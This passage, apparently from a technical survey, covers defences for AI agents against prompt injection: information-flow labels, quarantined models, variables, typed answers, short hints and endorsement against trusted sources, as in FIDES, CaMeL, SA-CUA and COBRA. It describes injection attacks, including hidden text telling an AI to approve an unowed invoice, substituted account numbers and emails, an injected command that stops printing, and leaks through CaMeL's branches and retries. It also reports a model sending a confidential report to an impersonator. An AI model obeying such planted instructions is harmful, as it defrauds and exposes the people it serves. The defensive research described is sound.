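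Keeping exceptions at a few marked points also reduces the work of checking them, provided that nothing can escape elsewhere. Rushby suggested a way to prove this for isolated components. If two components communicate through a shared piece of memory, X, one can cut the connection by replacing X with two separate pieces, so that the first component writes to X1 and the second reads from X2. If one can then prove that the components are isolated, X must have been the only channel between them, and an auditor can concentrate on what passes through it. The proof is feasible only for a small kernel. Rushby's example, a kernel built for the British military, occupied about 5,000 words of memory and did little except keep programs apart and pass signals between them.

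In a programming language, the type system has to provide this assurance. Sabelfeld and Sands give a short program that explains why a definition of permitted releases is not enough:

```
if true then l := h * h
else l := declassify(h * h)
```

Here h is secret and l is public. The condition is always true, so the program never reaches the declassify statement and releases the square of h from the unmarked first branch. Under delimited release, the program is still secure because the square is on the list of things it may reveal. An auditor who searched for declassify statements would find one that never runs and miss the line that releases the data. The type system that accompanies delimited release does require releases to go through marked statements, so it would reject this program.

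The argument for marked exceptions therefore holds, provided that the rest of the system enforces the rules and the exceptions are small enough for someone to review. KSOS met neither condition fully. Its operator had a tool that could change a file's classification without going through the official utility, and its privileged programs were too large to verify. Jif's exceptions were smaller, but its hand-written library labels left a gap in enforcement.

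### Convert first, then verify

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes a design for importing data from untrusted sources that avoids several of these problems. Documents such as PDF and Word files are very hard to check because their formats are complicated, and the software that reads them often has flaws that a malicious document can exploit. An attacker could therefore use such a document to take over a checker that opens it.

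The design therefore separates conversion from verification. A component on the untrusted side converts the document into a much simpler format. The result crosses a one-way connection to a verifier, which checks that the data follows the format's rules and that its contents make sense for their purpose. Only data that passes both checks reaches the protected system. The design assumes that an attacker may take control of the converter, because the converter has to open the original document. The verifier never opens that document, so it can be small enough to check thoroughly, like Rushby's censor. The one-way connection also prevents the protected system from sending secrets back to the converter.

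For the invoice, the converter could turn the supplier's PDF into a record with three fields: an amount, a currency and an account number. The verifier could then reject an amount that isn't a number, a currency the company doesn't use, or an account number of the wrong length. The record would have no field for a sentence telling an AI reader that the bank details have changed. The company would also have to write down what an acceptable invoice contains before building the verifier. The developers of KSOS never wrote down equivalent requirements for their privileged programs.

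The order matters because, if the company verified the PDF before converting it, a flaw in the converter could introduce something the verifier had never seen. Even when the company converts the PDF first, a compromised converter can put a criminal's account number in the right field, with the right number of digits. The verifier will accept that number unless the company has given it the supplier's real account number from another source.

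## Limiting what the parent reads: references and short typed answers

Designers of AI agents can keep untrusted text away from a parent, much as the import design does for its system. They can have the parent pass a worker's answer along without reading it, or make the worker choose its answer from a short list. Both methods limit how a hostile web page can affect the parent's reasoning, but they don't make the worker's answer more likely to be true.

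### Pointers in meta-execution and Mosaic

Meta-execution, Christiano's own design for a reasoning tree, lets workers handle messages they have not read. Each message consists of text and pointers to other messages or workers. A worker sees the text of a few messages and the names of their pointers, such as [purple]. The worker can open a pointer, which uses part of a fixed budget, or pass it on unopened. For example, it can tell another worker to "sort the list [purple]" and receive the reply "the sorted version is [black]" without reading either list.

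Christiano hoped this would also make the tree harder to attack. Suppose a worker misbehaves whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a question contains the phrase, the worker that receives it sees only "the sentence with list of words [x]", and separate workers read one word each. Together they may be able to work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the whole phrase.

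Ought (2018) included pointers in Mosaic. Participants in its experiments therefore worked under conditions similar to those Christiano imagined, seeing one workspace at a time and opening pointers when they needed more.

### Variables in CaMeL and FIDES

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a similar arrangement for AI agents, called the dual LLM pattern. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how it works. As in FIDES, only a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted data. It stores its results in a memory, and the planner, called the privileged model, can use them only by reference. For instance, the quarantined model might find an email address in a stranger's text and store it as $VAR. The privileged model can then send an email to $VAR without seeing the address.

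A variable in the dual LLM pattern works like a pointer in Christiano's meta-execution, which any worker with enough budget may open. In the strict form of the pattern, however, the privileged model may never open a variable, because the contents could be an attack.

Two systems from 2025 developed this pattern in different ways. In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner writes a whole program from the user's request before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks the labels. The program can contain branches, such as "if the balance is above a threshold, send an email", so its actions can depend on data the planner never reads. But the planner can't add a new step in response to a result.

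CaMeL's tracking is also weakest at these branches. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so a skipped assignment can leak a secret, as in Denning's "if a = 0" example. CaMeL also doesn't track the retry loop around its interpreter. Each attempt can reveal one bit, whether the policy blocked it, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts can extract a whole secret.

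The FIDES planner chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a plan in advance. It may open a variable, but doing so affects its own label.

### Following an account number through FIDES

Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay 48,200 euros to the account on the supplier's website. The request is public and trusted, so the planner's context starts with that label. In simplified form, the planner makes three calls:

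```
read_page(supplier_site)                          → #page
query_llm("Find the account number", #page)       → #account
send_money(amount = 48200, recipient = #account)
```

The first call returns the page with the label (public, untrusted). Reading the page would make the planner's context untrusted, so FIDES stores the page and its label and shows the planner only the name #page.

In the second call, the planner sends this name and a question to the quarantined model. FIDES replaces the name with the page's text, and the quarantined model returns an account number. The number inherits the page's label, and the planner again receives only a name for the number.

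The planner then requests the payment. Nothing untrusted has entered its context, so the decision to pay is trusted. Just before the call, FIDES replaces #account with the number and its label, and checks the call against the policy.

FIDES hides only the untrusted parts of what a tool returns. If an email has a trusted date and an untrusted body, the planner reads the date and sees a variable in place of the body. Willison's pattern hides both, so its planner has less information.

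FIDES blocks the payment if the policy requires trusted arguments, because the account number is untrusted. But when Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, they used a looser policy for payments, which checked the call's label and ignored its arguments' labels. Under that policy, the money goes to whatever account the website lists, even a criminal's. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies the FIDES design to browser agents, has a stricter test for trusted actions. An order or transfer fails this test if any value passed to it is untrusted, even one in an unopened variable.

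Passing the number by reference therefore stops text on the website from making the planner do something else, such as paying a second invoice. It doesn't protect against a wrong number, so the company still has to decide whether to endorse the one it received.

### What an unopened answer can still do

Costa and colleagues give an example in which a user wants three emails summarized and the summary sent to someone on Slack. The planner passes the emails to the quarantined model and sends the resulting summary without reading the emails or the summary. If one of the emails contains an instruction to write an empty summary, the planner still uses the right tool and the right recipient, but the message may be empty. A policy could prevent this by requiring the message to be trusted, but it would also block every accurate summary of an untrusted email.

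One AgentDojo attack makes a travel assistant tell the user that a certain place is "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". Costa and colleagues don't count this as a successful injection because it changes the text of the reply without changing the planner's actions. The reply keeps its untrusted label, so an interface could display a warning. But someone eventually has to read the answer, and here the user reads it without any quarantine and may book a trip because of it.

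Variables also don't hide the shape of the data. In another example, the user asks the assistant to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner can't see the channel names or the messages, but it can see how many items each channel returns. One channel returns an empty list, so the planner adds Alice to that channel. Anyone who could post in these channels could change the planner's choice, even if the planner never opened a variable.

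Even so, unopened variables protect the planner. In the AgentDojo tests, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner without policy checks. None succeeded against a planner that could pass variables but not open them. Against FIDES, which can open variables, 21 attacks succeeded without policy checks and none succeeded with them.

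### When the parent has to look

A planner can leave its variables closed only if it doesn't need their contents to choose its next step. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final reply would solve it whatever the data contained:

⋂_{d ∈ D} ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅

Here D is the set of possible states of the data, and ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that solve task t when the data is d. Queries to a model don't count as actions. Paying whatever account the website lists is data independent, because the same three calls work for every account number. Paying only if the website confirms that the goods have shipped is data dependent, because whether a payment is correct depends on the page's content.

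In AgentDojo, data-dependent tasks make up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. A planner that can't see the data may guess. In some travel tasks, a planner without access to the ratings recommended the correct highly rated hotel, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

Because opening an untrusted variable taints the planner's context, data-dependent tasks often need human approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* measured how many AgentDojo tasks different agents completed without any human approval, using the model o3-mini:

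| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| no labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| labels, but no variables | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

Variables account for much of the improvement from the second row to the third, and PRUDENTIA's planning accounts for the further gain in the last row. In the same paper's test on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals. WASP suits the method unusually well because the user only wants to upvote or comment on a post, and the agent can do either without reading what strangers have written.

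Bug fixing is a much harder case, because a programmer's assistant can't repair a fault without knowing what it is, and the description may come from a stranger. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets the parent create a temporary child that inherits its context. The child reads the untrusted material and returns an answer in a restricted format, while the parent's context and label remain unchanged. The format determines how much the parent learns about the material.

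### Answers with only a few possible values

As with the list of approved account numbers, a worker that must choose one of n answers can pass on at most log₂ n bits. That is one bit for a yes-or-no question and three bits for a question with eight options. n must include every outcome the parent can distinguish. If the worker might also fail to reply, a yes-or-no question has three outcomes, and the worker can pass on up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

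FIDES can record this limit in the label. Costa and colleagues order types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

An enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is text of any length. Each value gets a security label and a type, so a policy can treat an untrusted yes-or-no answer differently from an untrusted paragraph.

In their example, a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns true or false, and the planner reads this answer. If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading.

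The planner's context now contains untrusted data, so a strict policy would block the calendar event. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could allow it because "the influence of untrusted information is limited to 1 bit". They left this rule out of their tests because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The FIDES results therefore provide no evidence for or against it.

The best evidence on typed answers comes from Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They let a quarantined agent send a privileged agent only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. They built three agents this way and compared them with ordinary agents that read everything.

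| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed | Attacks succeeding, ordinary | Attacks succeeding, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent needs to know whether customers like a product, but any review could contain an attack. The quarantined agent therefore gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The pair has 121 possible values, or about 6.9 bits. The privileged agent sees the number of reviews and the median of each score.

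The calendar agent gets a list of times from a fixed set of one-hour slots. The bug-fixing agent gets a bug category and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given as a file number and line numbers. A planner that has never seen the bug report then writes three possible repair plans. A judge that has seen the report picks the best plan and returns only its number.

Typed answers hardly reduced performance in the first two cases, because a score or a time slot contains nearly everything the parent needs. They reduced it much more in bug fixing, probably because the written explanation in a bug report often matters for the repair, as Jacob and colleagues suggest.

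Their argument for safety differs from the one in FIDES. They allow whole numbers of any size, so their types don't always limit the number of bits. They argue instead that a number can't express an instruction. This is reasonable for a single number, but a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence in character codes, so they also limit the length of lists. Meta-execution deliberately used this kind of encoding to turn a message into text, one character code at a time, and each code could be reduced to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the number is even. A parent that asks enough small questions can therefore receive any text.

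### Christiano's case for simple messages

Christiano gave a more general argument that simple messages are safe. He defined an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a worker stop behaving cooperatively. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one worker, and let k⁰ be the complexity at which the tree stops dividing questions. He hoped that

kᴬ > k⁰

If this holds, the tree can split any question complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one. Subverting the group then takes a more complex attack than subverting one worker. Christiano hoped to repeat this step, building groups out of groups, until no one could feasibly find an attack. He called this security amplification.

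The argument needs a measure of complexity. Christiano imagined choosing a question at random by any method that was not actively malicious. Half of the time, he would choose a random question and then take a random subquestion that came up while answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability of getting question Q, its complexity in bits is

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

A question that comes up once in 1,024 random draws has a complexity of 10 bits. Complexity therefore measures how long it would take to find a given question by drawing at random.

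A subquestion is not automatically simpler than its parent. "When did [a] happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If each question Qᵢ that could lead to subquestion Q′ has N subquestions, then

µ(Q′) > Σᵢ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The factor of 2 arises because he takes a subquestion only half of the time. If N is 16, the divisor is 32, or 2⁵, so the subquestion is sure to be simpler than its parent only if it leaves out about five bits of information about the parent. A worker that copies most of the original question into every subquestion gains no security.

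Christiano also considered how simple a message must be to be safe. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 2 million a year. He thought that testing 100 million random questions for attacks was feasible, and expected a careful human reader to survive them. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He wasn't sure where between the two attacks would begin. These are his intuitions about human readers, and he expected someone to find a better definition of complexity.

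He later conceded that meta-execution could not work on its own, although he still considered the basic approach plausible. He had already described several difficulties. Some skills don't divide well, such as translation, which suffers if no translator sees the whole sentence. Hiding individual words also doesn't help against a persuasive but wrong argument, because some worker eventually has to judge the argument. And workers who are each cooperative might still behave badly as a group.

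Ought tried limiting message size with human participants. It first gave people about 90 seconds per workspace, but this made them work frantically. It later preferred to limit how much people could read and write in each workspace, for example to 400 characters. This limit was meant to make people divide their work, and it was far too loose for Christiano's security argument. With the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, 400 characters can carry 400 × log₂ 95 ≈ 2,628 bits. Dividing the work was also slow, with reading comprehension questions that take one person 5–10 minutes taking at least one or two hours.

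A channel's capacity depends on how many different messages a worker could send, while Christiano's complexity depends on how unusual a particular message is. Most 400-character messages in English are much less complex than a random string of the same length. If a worker can choose between only two replies and one of them is "not playing solitaire", the channel carries one bit, but that reply would still break a reader who is vulnerable to the phrase. Jacob and colleagues avoid this problem by having the designer write and vet every option in advance.

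### A test with 100 characters

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tests whether short free text is safe for current models. One agent reads an untrusted bug report but can't change code, and a second agent changes the code without ever seeing the report. At each step, the first agent may send the second a hint of up to 100 characters. The first agent can see what the second has done so far, so it only has to send what is missing.

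With GPT-5.2, this was enough for the pair to fix 62.5% of the bugs in a set of 232, compared with 61.2% for a single undefended agent. When the agents couldn't communicate at all, they fixed none. On AgentDojo, a version with 200-character hints completed 62.9% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for CaMeL. Hu and colleagues had limited CaMeL to three attempts per task to save money, which lowered its score from around 35%.

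The standard attacks on the bug-fixing agent succeeded 97% of the time without a defence and never with one. Hu and colleagues then designed a stronger attack against their own system. An attacking model revised its hints up to 100 times in response to feedback, and they repeated this ten times for each of two malicious goals. They hid the resulting hints in bug reports, along with an instruction to copy them word for word. The first agent always copied the hints when tested alone. In the full system, the second agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%.

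This is encouraging for Christiano's hypothesis but far from confirms it. The attacker produced at most 2,000 candidate hints. Christiano guessed that some deliberate selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. Even at the top of that range, the search would equal only 2 million random messages, compared with the 100 million he felt safe with. The second agent also had a warning not to trust the hints, and a separate model screened each hint before it arrived, so length was not the only protection.

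In a smaller experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the limit from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more successful. They tested usefulness on only 20 bugs, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. Short text preserves much more of the agent's ability to fix bugs than the typed answers of Jacob and colleagues, but unlike them, it doesn't guarantee that no instruction can get through.

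### One bit can choose the payment

Christiano's argument and the experiments are about keeping the parent on task, but a cooperative parent can still act on a false answer.

Suppose worker A reads a supplier's website and emails, then answers "pay" or "do not pay". The supplier never delivered the goods but hid a sentence in an email telling AI readers to approve the invoice. A replies "pay". The parent reads only this vetted word, which carries one bit and contains no instruction, but the company still pays 48,200 euros it doesn't owe.

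An example from Costa and colleagues has the same weakness. A user asks the assistant to book a hotel in Paris if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews, the planner opens a variable containing only "true", and the assistant books the room. A hotel owner who could plant text in the reviews would need to control only that one value to get the booking, and the small-domain rule would allow it.

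Kravchenko and colleagues check that a child's answer has a permitted form, but they point out that a malicious child can still choose a permitted value that is false. They therefore treat trusting the value as a separate decision, for which the people who set up the system are responsible. Similarly, *SPA* keeps the untrusted label even on output that follows a declared format. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their types don't prevent deception, and they leave misleading answers out of their threat model. Their 0% attack rates therefore show that no injected instruction got through, but don't rule out misleading scores and line numbers.

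### When to count bits and when to count costs

If A is the set of permitted answers and L(a) is the company's loss when it acts on answer a, an attacker who controls the worker can cause a loss of

max L(a), over all a in A

The number of options does not appear in this formula. The invoice tree could use any of these answers:

| Answer | Options | Bits | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| folder in which to file the invoice | 1,024 | 10 | an employee has to search for it |
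| pay or do not pay | 2 | 1 | the company pays 48,200 euros it does not owe |
| ten-digit account number | 10¹⁰ | 33.2 | a criminal receives 48,200 euros |

The first answer carries ten times as much information as the second but can do far less damage. A policy that accepted one-bit answers and rejected ten-bit answers would therefore accept the more dangerous of the two and reject the safer one. The third answer is a whole number, so the types of Jacob and colleagues would allow it, but an attacker can replace the supplier's account number with another number of the same type.

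Bits are the right measure when the harm depends on how much information gets through, as it does most clearly with secrets. The supplier needed 17 yes-or-no answers to find the price cap, and five answers would have left it with about 3,100 possible caps. Bits are also useful when the parent is free to decide what an answer means. If a planner with many tools reads a paragraph from a stranger, nobody can list everything it might do next, so the company can't calculate the worst loss. The company can still limit the size of the message, which makes it harder for the stranger to fit in a working instruction.

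When someone has decided in advance what the parent will do with each answer, the company should measure the options by their consequences, which it can compare before the worker reads anything. It can accept an untrusted answer to the filing question without further checks. It should treat the answer to "pay or do not pay" as untrusted even though that answer carries only one bit.

The company can also choose answer options that do little harm when wrong. It could let worker A answer only "continue" or "hold for review", with "continue" doing no more than letting the other checks go ahead. An attacker who controls A could then delay an honest invoice or fail to stop a false one, but could not cause a payment that the other checks would have refused. This works only if those checks use trusted information, which the company does not yet have about a new supplier's account number.

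## Checking an answer against something its author could not influence

If the company has paid a supplier before, it can compare the account number on file with the one worker A finds on the website. Someone who edits the website can't edit the company's files, so a criminal's number will not match. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, built an agent called SA-CUA that endorses values by making comparisons like this.

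SA-CUA operates an ordinary desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. As in FIDES, a planner chooses the actions, and a quarantined model's typed answers reach it as variables it has not read. The quarantined model sees the whole screen, while the planner's screenshots are blacked out except for regions that a set of rules classifies as controlled only by the operator of the site or program. The planner can pass a variable to the user in its final reply without endorsing it, but must endorse it before reading it or using it in an action with consequences.

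### Forming the expectation first

To endorse a value, SA-CUA first works out what the value should be. The component that does this uses only trusted sources and never sees the candidate, meaning the value that came from the screen. Fixed code then compares the two and raises the candidate's label only if they match. In symbols:

E = f(T)

endorse v only if norm(v) ∈ E

T is the trusted information, f is the procedure that derives the expectation from it, and E is the set of acceptable values. The candidate is v, and norm removes differences in formatting, such as spaces in an account number. Because E is computed without v, an attacker who controls v can block the endorsement with a wrong value but can't add a value to E. Seip and colleagues call this robust endorsement. The attacker can still affect whether the endorsement happens, so this endorsement is closer to the checked endorsement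 of Askarov and Myers.

If a second model were asked whether the candidate looks right, the candidate's author could still influence the result, because the model would have to read the candidate. For example, a software package's author could put a claim that it is the right package in its name.

If E contains a single value, the agent could use that value and ignore the screen, but the comparison is still useful when the value might be wrong. For example, a model may misremember the name of a package, but a forum post is unlikely to contain the same mistake by chance. If E contains several values, the attacker can choose among them.

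### Where expectations come from

SA-CUA has several sources of expectation, and they differ in how much choice they leave an attacker.

| Source | What the value must match | What an attacker could still choose |
|---|---|---|
| user's instruction | a whole term in the instruction | another term of the same type in the instruction |
| model's memory | the value the model recalls from a description | nothing, if the model remembers correctly |
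| planner's shortlist | one of the candidates the planner listed | any candidate on the list |
| curated index, such as Ubuntu's software archive | a name in the index | any other package in the index |
| approved website | the answer a model finds there without knowing the candidate | whatever outsiders can publish on that site |
| format | the form of, say, a version number | any value of that form |

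The format check does not really provide an independent expectation of what the answer should be. SA-CUA can also check a Node.js version against the official list of releases, but an attacker could still pick an old release from that list. Finding a package name in an index is also not enough if anyone can register names there, so SA-CUA requires further evidence for packages on PyPI, the main public index for Python.

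An approved website can still contain unreliable material. In the tests, Seip and colleagues treated GitHub as a reference, although anyone can publish code on it. They acknowledge that someone could manipulate it, but some tasks would be impossible without it.

The attacker must not choose which evidence the code consults either. SA-CUA therefore takes its search terms from trusted context. *Trident* (2026), another design for securing agents, applies the same principle to search results. It keeps the sender's address in a result untrusted, because changing the text of an email can change which email the search returns. For the invoice, the company should look up the account on file using the supplier's name in the employee's request, because using the name printed on the invoice would let whoever wrote the invoice choose the record.

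In one run, the user asked SA-CUA to copy a link from a Reddit thread and install a plugin for the text editor Vim. The real plugin belongs to a GitHub user called tpope, but the link in the thread said "tpepe". The link didn't match what the model remembered, and a first search on GitHub didn't confirm the link. The planner then checked the name it remembered against GitHub, found a match, and installed the real plugin.

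### Checking a command part by part

SA-CUA rejects free text because code can't easily compare it with what was expected. It makes an exception for shell commands, which many tasks require. No rule about permitted characters would allow `sudo apt-get install -y htop`, which installs a program, while blocking `rm -f ~/BankStatement.pdf`, which deletes a file.

The code therefore splits the command into programs, options and arguments. It rejects loops, unknown programs and commands nested inside other commands. It then looks up what each program can do, such as downloading data or writing files, and rejects the command if that exceeds what the planner declared for the task.

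A command that passes can be endorsed if it is a standard operation whose arguments all appear in the user's instruction, if each argument passes its own check, or if an approved web page contains a command with the same parts. The code then rebuilds the command from the checked parts, so the agent never runs the original text.

One test attack is an instruction for the agent to run `sudo systemctl stop cups`, which turns off printing, before it downloads a project called ChatOverflow. The planner has declared that the task needs to download and write files. The download command passes because GitHub is an approved site and a search based on the user's description finds the same project. The code blocks the command that stops printing because stopping a service needs a capability the planner did not declare.

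The planner can widen its declaration after a refusal, as it did in a run where a colleague's instructions for changing the default text editor involved writing to a file. The capability check therefore depends partly on the planner's judgement of what the task requires.

### Sending vague tasks back

If a user writes "follow the instructions on screen", the untrusted page defines the whole task, so there is nothing to check the page against. Before starting, SA-CUA has a model judge whether the instruction describes every value precisely enough to endorse. The instruction can describe a value without naming it, as in "Install the package that prints colored output to the terminal". If the instruction is too vague, SA-CUA asks the user to make it more specific. In the experiments, a more detailed version of the task automatically replaced the vague one, so the results assume that users clarify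 their requests well.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a related agent called COBRA. Before it reads any untrusted content, COBRA writes a plan with limits on each action and asks the user for missing values. It asked in 20 of 22 cases where the request left out something important, and in none of the 11 cases where the request was complete.

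In runs without an attack, COBRA completed 10 of 11 tasks when a simulated user supplied the missing value. When the user instead authorised the agent to use the record on file, COBRA completed none and stopped safely each time.

An independent expectation can still be wrong. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the correct limits for 30 cases by hand and compared them with COBRA's. COBRA's limits gave the right decisions in 28 cases. In one case they blocked an action the user had authorised, and in another they allowed an action the user had not authorised.

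### Attacks that replace the value

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA on three sets of tasks with injections:

- In 42 tasks adapted from WASP, the agent can finish without reading the injection.
- In 65 tasks adapted from the benchmark RedTeamCUA, the injection presents a harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task.
- In 78 new tasks, the injection replaces a value the user needs with another of the same type.

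Some of the new tasks closely resemble the invoice example. The user asks the agent to collect invoices from named suppliers and forward them to a colleague in accounts. The inbox also contains a fake invoice from an address at acme-suppliers.com, while the real supplier uses acme-supplies.com. A typed answer doesn't stop this attack because both email addresses are valid. SA-CUA can take the expected address from a list of open invoices in the user's own files.

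*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in its own browser agent, which relies on typed answers. An attacker could make the quarantined model identify the wrong item in a list, and the agent would then act on it. The paper suggests asking about all the items in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

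Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of the design in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL's plan-first method to agents that work from a screen. These are the results with the model Qwen3.8-27B as the planner:

| Tasks | Attacks succeeding, unprotected | Completed, unprotected | Completed, CaMeL-CUA | Completed, SA-CUA |
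|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| RedTeamCUA | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| replaced values | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld (no attacks) | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| UCM-B (no attacks) | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while the completion rates are averages. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or CaMeL-CUA with either this planner or GPT-5.6-Luna.

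SA-CUA completed 83.3% of the RedTeamCUA tasks where the user's instruction described a value without stating it, while CaMeL-CUA completed 9.0%. The perfect security scores are weaker evidence than they look. CaMeL-CUA often failed before an attack could affect the outcome, and it completed none of the email tasks. Zingrillo and colleagues also attacked an agent of the same design by manipulating what appeared on its screen, and in 65 of 74 cases it took a dangerous branch of its own plan.

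In a separate test of SA-CUA, Seip and colleagues removed the endorsement tools and the policy checks and let the planner read typed answers directly. Attacks then succeeded in 3.8% of the tasks with replaced values and 1.5% of the RedTeamCUA tasks, so most of the protection in these tests came from hiding the injected text rather than from endorsement or the policy checks. Forty of the 78 tasks use the same Reddit thread, which limits their variety.

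Strong models sometimes resist these attacks without such a system. On ten of the harder tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed every task and resisted every attack with only its provider's default safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to resist two of the attacks, both times sending a confidential sales report to someone who impersonated a colleague using a similar email address.

### What the checks cost

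On UCM-B, a set of harmless tasks from Nikolić and colleagues, SA-CUA completed 50.5% and the unprotected agent completed 90.9%. Using GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner hardly changed this. About half of these tasks require information from untrusted parts of a page. SA-CUA can report such information to the user without endorsing it, but can't act on it unless it finds independent evidence.

The black regions cause failures too. Seip and colleagues designed the rules to hide anything doubtful, and on 160 test screens no untrusted free text remained visible. But when Qwen3.8-27B wrote the rules, SA-CUA also hid 76.8% of the trusted elements. Some tasks failed because the planner couldn't find a button, such as the one that sorts flights by price.

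In successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA's planner used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Reusing stored computation for repeated text reduces the cost to 4.2 times the unprotected agent's. Nearly three-quarters of the tokens were instructions and tool descriptions that the planner received again at every step, so training a model to work this way might reduce the cost.

### The supplier's bank account

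For an existing supplier, the company can apply the method directly. The employee names the supplier, and code retrieves the account number on file. Worker A then reports the number on the website without having seen the one on file. The company endorses the number if the two numbers match and stops the payment if they differ, as they would if a criminal had changed the one on the website.

The payment also stops if the supplier really has changed banks, because the comparison can't distinguish this from fraud. The company then needs other evidence. It could call the supplier at the phone number in the signed contract, rather than one from the website.

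A new supplier has no account on file to check against. In an almost identical UCM-B task, the user asks the agent to send $100 to a shop using the correct account number, which appears only on an untrusted page. The unprotected agent completes the task, but SA-CUA doesn't. The company could follow COBRA and ask the employee for the number before any worker opens the website. This helps only if the employee gets it from an independent source, such as the contract.

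The invoice amount needs a similar check. SA-CUA sometimes shows the planner an isolated price or reference number from an untrusted region without endorsement, because such a short value can't express an instruction. It also treats whatever the planner types as trusted, so a false amount could reach a payment form unchecked. For invoices, the company should turn off this exception to endorsement and compare the amount with its own purchase order.

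### Answers that are easy to verify

Sometimes the parent can check an answer without knowing in advance what it should be. Suppose a worker says that 8,051 is 83 × 97. The parent multiplies the two numbers and gets 8,051, so it doesn't matter who the worker is or what it has read. Factoring a number with hundreds of digits can be infeasible, but checking the factors takes a computer a fraction of a second. In the earlier notation, E is now the set of all answers that pass a test, and nobody has to list them.

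The company could use this to match a payment to its orders. With 40 open orders, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. If a worker reports that the invoice covers orders of 19,750, 16,300 and 12,150 euros, code can look up the three amounts in the company's records and confirm that they add up to 48,200. But other combinations might have the same total, and the sum doesn't prove that the goods arrived. If the worker instead replies that no combination fits, code can't check that as quickly.

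A formal proof also lets the parent verify an answer without trusting its author. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. But a malicious file can change how Lean interprets a theorem's statement, so that the file appears to prove one thing while proving another. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

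For high-risk cases, it recommends writing the statement separately in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator then builds the untrusted proof in isolation and checks it against that statement. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes Lean's core checker.

This makes the statement the expectation, so someone other than the worker must write it. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, one participant warned against generating these trusted statements automatically from an untrusted source such as an AI. A worker who wrote both the statement and the proof could prove something easier than what the parent asked. The Lean Language Reference notes that users still have to trust Lean's logic, its core checker, comparator and the isolated environment.

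### Answering again without the untrusted input

A parent can avoid endorsement altogether if it can get the same answer from trusted material alone. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, developed a method for this. They run the model on all the documents, then test whether it could have produced nearly the same answer without the untrusted ones:

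U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

Here x is the question, y is the original answer, C is the full set of documents, and C′ contains only those with the better label. U measures how well the model predicts the answer from the documents, and λ is the largest drop in U the user will accept.

If the drop is small enough, the system runs the model again on C′ and returns the new answer with the better label. It can't relabel y, because the untrusted documents may have influenced y. An attacker can still affect whether the test succeeds, but the model doesn't see the attacker's text when it generates the new answer. If the excluded documents are secret, the test's result can leak information about them, as the verdicts of FlowSeal's checker can.

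In tests with agent conversations, the method gave a less restrictive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. The baseline was the model's own prediction of the label. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could use such a method, but they left it out for simplicity.

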